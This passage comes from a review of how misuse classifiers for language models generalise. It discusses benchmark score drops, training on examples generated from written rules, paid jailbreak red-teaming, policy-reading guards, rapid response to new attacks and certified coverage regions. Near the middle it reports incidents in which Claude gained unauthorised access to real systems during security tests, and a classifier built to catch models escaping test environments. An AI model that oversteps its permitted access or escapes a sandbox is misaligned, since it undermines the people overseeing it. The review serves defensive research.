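| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Most of the drop remains for the three classifiers with the best overall scores. But LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent 26-point loss comes almost entirely from the mixture. It caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets.

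Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's performance dropped little from the public prompts to the new ones because it was already poor on the public ones. It correctly flagged about half of the harmful prompts in each set and got a third of the harmless ones wrong. It also seems to have given no usable verdict on about 38% of harmful prompts, since it flagged 49.9% and allowed 12.5%. Sometimes it answered the request instead of classifying it. IBM's larger Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B did about as well on the new prompts and far better on the public ones, so the size of the drop is a poor way to choose a classifier.

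Qwen3Guard's drop of more than 50 points is too large to be explained by chance, since the margin of error with 145 prompts is about 8 points. But the new prompts may also have been harder than the public ones. Young describes them as less openly harmful and acknowledges that they may be biased towards styles of attack expected to succeed. One example includes a question about what protects against social engineering, which an honest user might well ask. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, but they may have known more about the prompts' purpose than any classifier could infer from the text.

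Public prompts also differ greatly in difficulty, and some are hard to classify despite being public. Averaged over the ten classifiers, error rates were between 9% and 28% on the categories of the public benchmark JailbreakBench, but about 55% on two other public collections.

The remaining explanation is that some classifiers were trained on the public prompts, or on close copies of them, which would inflate their public scores. Young suspects this but acknowledges that the data cannot prove it. A better test would have the same people write two sets of prompts to the same instructions, publish one and keep the other secret, then compare later classifiers' scores on the two sets. The study is good evidence that three leading classifiers missed at least half of the harmful prompts in one new set, but it doesn't show how much of the drop in scores occurred because the prompts were new.

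Tests on public data alone would not have revealed the problem. WildGuard-7B averaged an F1 score of 88.0 on five public sets of prompts in the comparison by Zaratiana and colleagues, close to the best average of 89.4. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a review of such classifiers, also concludes that many do not adapt easily to other language models, types of attack or settings.

### Examples made from written rules

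Developers can reduce their dependence on recorded misuse by generating examples of it. Sharma and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted topics. For chemical weapons, one forbidden topic is buying restricted chemicals, and one permitted topic is high-school chemistry.
2. Have a language model without safety training write requests on every topic, with replies.
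3. Reword and translate these examples, and have a model invent further attempts at misuse.
4. Add harmless text from other sources and train the classifier on everything.

The classifiers can be trained before any real case occurs, and they learn the boundary between permitted and prohibited content partly from the permitted topics. The main test used 5,681 attempts to obtain information about chemical weapons, made with techniques excluded from the training data. The classifiers reduced the share of successful attempts from 86% to less than 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

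This is strong evidence about how the classifier handles new ways of asking for something the rules already forbid. All the attempts concerned the same ten questions, so they do not show how it would handle a kind of harm the constitution omits. The robot studies had the same limitation when they held out tasks but not types of failure.

The researchers also paid people to attack an earlier prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none found a method that produced detailed answers to all ten test questions. But it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

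Cunningham and colleagues repeated this kind of test on later versions. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older design and one in 198,000 attempts on the newest. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none 12% of the time, so this comparison alone is weak evidence of progress. The three newer designs together had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate. This is better evidence, although the questions and rewards changed between tests. However, expert testers outside the programme found general methods of defeating one of the intermediate designs.

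They also tested classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work was not in the training data. The best version of the low-compute first-stage classifier let about 1.4% of these attempts succeed. Holding out testers is a stricter test than splitting the exchanges at random, because each tester tends to reuse a few approaches.

Generated examples can make a classifier worse when good real ones are available. Markov and colleagues found this when they added a large amount of unchecked synthetic text to a large set of carefully labelled real examples. They had labelled each synthetic text according to what they had asked GPT-3 to write, whether or not it had done so, and they suspect that the resulting label errors caused the decline. Rules are therefore most useful for misuse that is too rare or too dangerous for anyone to collect many real examples.

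A constitution defines what counts as a failure, as the function *ℓ* does for a learned barrier. The people who write it must think of a hazard to include it, but they don't need to have seen it happen.

### Giving the classifier a policy to read

Some classifiers let developers change the rules without retraining. One example is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in 2025. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) lists it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, with versions of 20 billion and 120 billion parameters.

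*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter for AI coding assistants. A company writes its policy in a file in ordinary language. The filter intercepts each employee's request and gives gpt-oss-safeguard the policy as its instructions and the request as the text to judge. The model returns a decision and the categories that apply. The company can forbid something new by editing the file.

Misuse classifiers add computation to every request. According to *LPG* (2026), classifiers that write out their reasoning before deciding take more than ten times as long, which is too slow for live moderation. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a faster classifier with editable policies. It classified 93.7% of 7,033 test cases correctly, taking an average of 58 milliseconds per case.

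A model can fail to recognise a hazard that its policy covers. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested the larger gpt-oss-safeguard on instructions for a robot. In the harmful versions, the context implied the harm without stating it. The model flagged none of the harmless instructions, but it missed 69% of the harmful ones under one policy and 74% under another. The alarm threshold was strict, and both policies followed categories designed for text classifiers, so a policy written for robots might work better. Still, the result supports the suspicion that implied harm is difficult in itself, because the model missed most of the harmful instructions even though a classifier that reads its rules afresh each time has less reason to depend on familiar examples.

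### Updating from a few cases

Since some new misuse will get through, a third approach is to update the classifier quickly to block it. *Rapid Response* (2024) starts with a few observed attacks of a new kind. A language model summarises the strategy behind each one and writes many variations. Developers then use these, along with harmless requests, to update the classifier. In one version, they retrain it and then adjust the threshold so that it refuses as many requests as before. Several methods substantially reduced the success of the new attacks, and the defence tended to improve with more observed examples.

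The approach works only after someone notices the first case of a new kind of misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four ways the company finds suspicious activity: detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Intelligence partners and public sources matter most for unrecorded kinds of misuse, because they do not depend on an existing classifier.

An alarm about known misuse can also lead investigators to misuse they didn't know about. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a classifier that blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering a virus. Investigators then found a platform that gave researchers in unsupported regions access to the company's models. Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards, but the operator returned within days.

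Anthropic also built a classifier after discovering a failure of its own models. In July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It monitors the model rather than its users, but it shows how a previously unrecorded kind of incident can be monitored within weeks.

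Searching old logs can shorten the delay further if the search covers the part of the log that contains the incidents. Anthropic found the three incidents in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, a wider search later found a fourth, which occurred in January 2026, about six months before the company reported the first three.

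### Proving that a classifier covers a region

All the tests so far cover only prompts that someone tried. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) try to prove that a classifier flags every point in a region of its internal space. Just before its final step, the classifier represents a prompt as a list of numbers, which is a point in this space. It then multiplies each number by a weight *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a score. A higher sum always gives a higher score, so if the classifier flags the point with the lowest sum in a region, it flags every point in that region.

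The simplest region is a box around the points for known harmful prompts, where each number has a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*:

lowest sum = *b* + (the smaller of *wl* and *wu*, added up over all the numbers)

Suppose there are two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1, and *b* is zero. In the harmful prompts, the first number ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 4. The lowest sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, which gives a score of 0.12. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the box fails, although a more typical point, with values of 2 and 1, scores 0.95. There may be no real prompts at the failing corner.

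Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers of different sizes and drew boxes using 10,000 toxic statements. Every arrangement of boxes failed for every classifier. These failures are less informative than they sound, because the classifiers missed some of the 10,000 statements, with scores between 0.002 and 0.070, and any box containing a missed statement must fail. Ordinary testing would have found those misses without a proof. The boxes also covered new prompts poorly. For the largest classifier, a box built from 9,900 statements contained only 23% of another 100 from the same dataset.

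Their other method models the harmful points with bell-shaped distributions and calculates what share of these distributions lies above the threshold. The table compares this share with ordinary test results. The lower threshold catches all 100 harmful test prompts.

| Classifier built from | AUROC in testing | Share covered, usual threshold | Share covered, lower threshold | False positive rate, lower threshold |
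|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.956 | 55% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 0.823 | 90% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.994 | 80% | 80% | 3% |

GPT-2 was the worst classifier in testing but had the highest coverage at the usual threshold. Its 98% coverage at the lower threshold means little because it also flagged 83 of 100 harmless prompts. The coverage figure depends on how well the clouds match the real points, and Llama required a simple kind of cloud that doesn't account for how the numbers vary together.

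These regions resemble the safe set of a control barrier function, since both extend a claim from recorded examples to the points between them. But a barrier proof shows that the system will always have an action that keeps it inside the safe set. The proof for a classifier covers only the classifier's final step at a single moment, so it can't show that the earlier steps will place a new harmful prompt inside the region.

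The two methods also handle unfamiliar cases in opposite ways. Robey and colleagues' barrier labels everything just outside the recorded runs as unsafe. The classifier's certified region contains known harm, and inputs outside that region are not guaranteed to trigger an alarm. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate does not cover kinds of harm missing from their sample, such as privacy violations.

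### What carries over from physical systems

Misuse, like robot violations, is rare, so the base-rate problem applies here too. If 0.017% of requests were hateful threats and a classifier caught 90% of them with a false positive rate of 0.1%, only about 13% of the requests it flagged would be hateful threats.

Selective labels are a milder problem here than for robots, because a person can still read a blocked request and decide whether it broke the rules. But the reviewer can't know what the user would have done with the answer. Coverage also depends on whether the classifier is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a case where it was not.

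Two people may send identical requests about a virus, one to develop a vaccine and the other to develop a weapon. As in the example of two warehouses with the same log, a classifier that reads only the request will be wrong about one of them. Anthropic reports a similar difficulty with biology in general, and with a buyer of military goods whose requests each looked mundane. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company takes the cautious approach of having its Fable 5 model pass requests in fields such as virology and toxicology to another model, Opus 5. This reduces the risk, but it also means that professional biologists cannot yet use Fable 5 for their research.

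Logs of detected misuse have a survivorship bias. Anthropic notes that openly malicious requests often come from less sophisticated people, while others hide their intent. The logs probably contain too many of the open requests, so a classifier trained on them would learn most about the misuse that is easiest to detect.

### People who respond to the classifier

People change their behaviour in response to a misuse classifier, unlike the obstacles a robot's monitor has to detect. A robot that cannot detect glass doors will hit them only as often as it meets them. But someone who finds a gap in a classifier can use it again and tell others, so a gap that affects almost no ordinary requests could soon account for most of the misuse that the classifier misses.

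People attacking a language model can choose their next attempt after seeing which ones failed, and this undermines several of the statistical methods that work for robots. The Good–Turing estimate and conformal thresholds both require new cases to resemble the recorded ones, and these attempts may not. A success rate below 5% is an average over a fixed set of attempts, and the rate could be much higher for a person who learns from each refusal. Tests with paid attackers, like those of Cunningham and colleagues, are more realistic because the attackers can adapt, although they may have less time and motivation than a real adversary.

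Blocking individual users has limited effect for the same reason. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes networks of fraudulent accounts in which a new account replaces each banned one. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once.

Text also lacks the known dynamics that let a barrier function extrapolate. A conversation can move from cooking to chemistry in one sentence, whereas a car's speed limits where it can be a second later. Developers can calculate a language model's probability for each possible next word, but they have no equation for what the user will ask next or how much harm an answer will do once someone acts on it.
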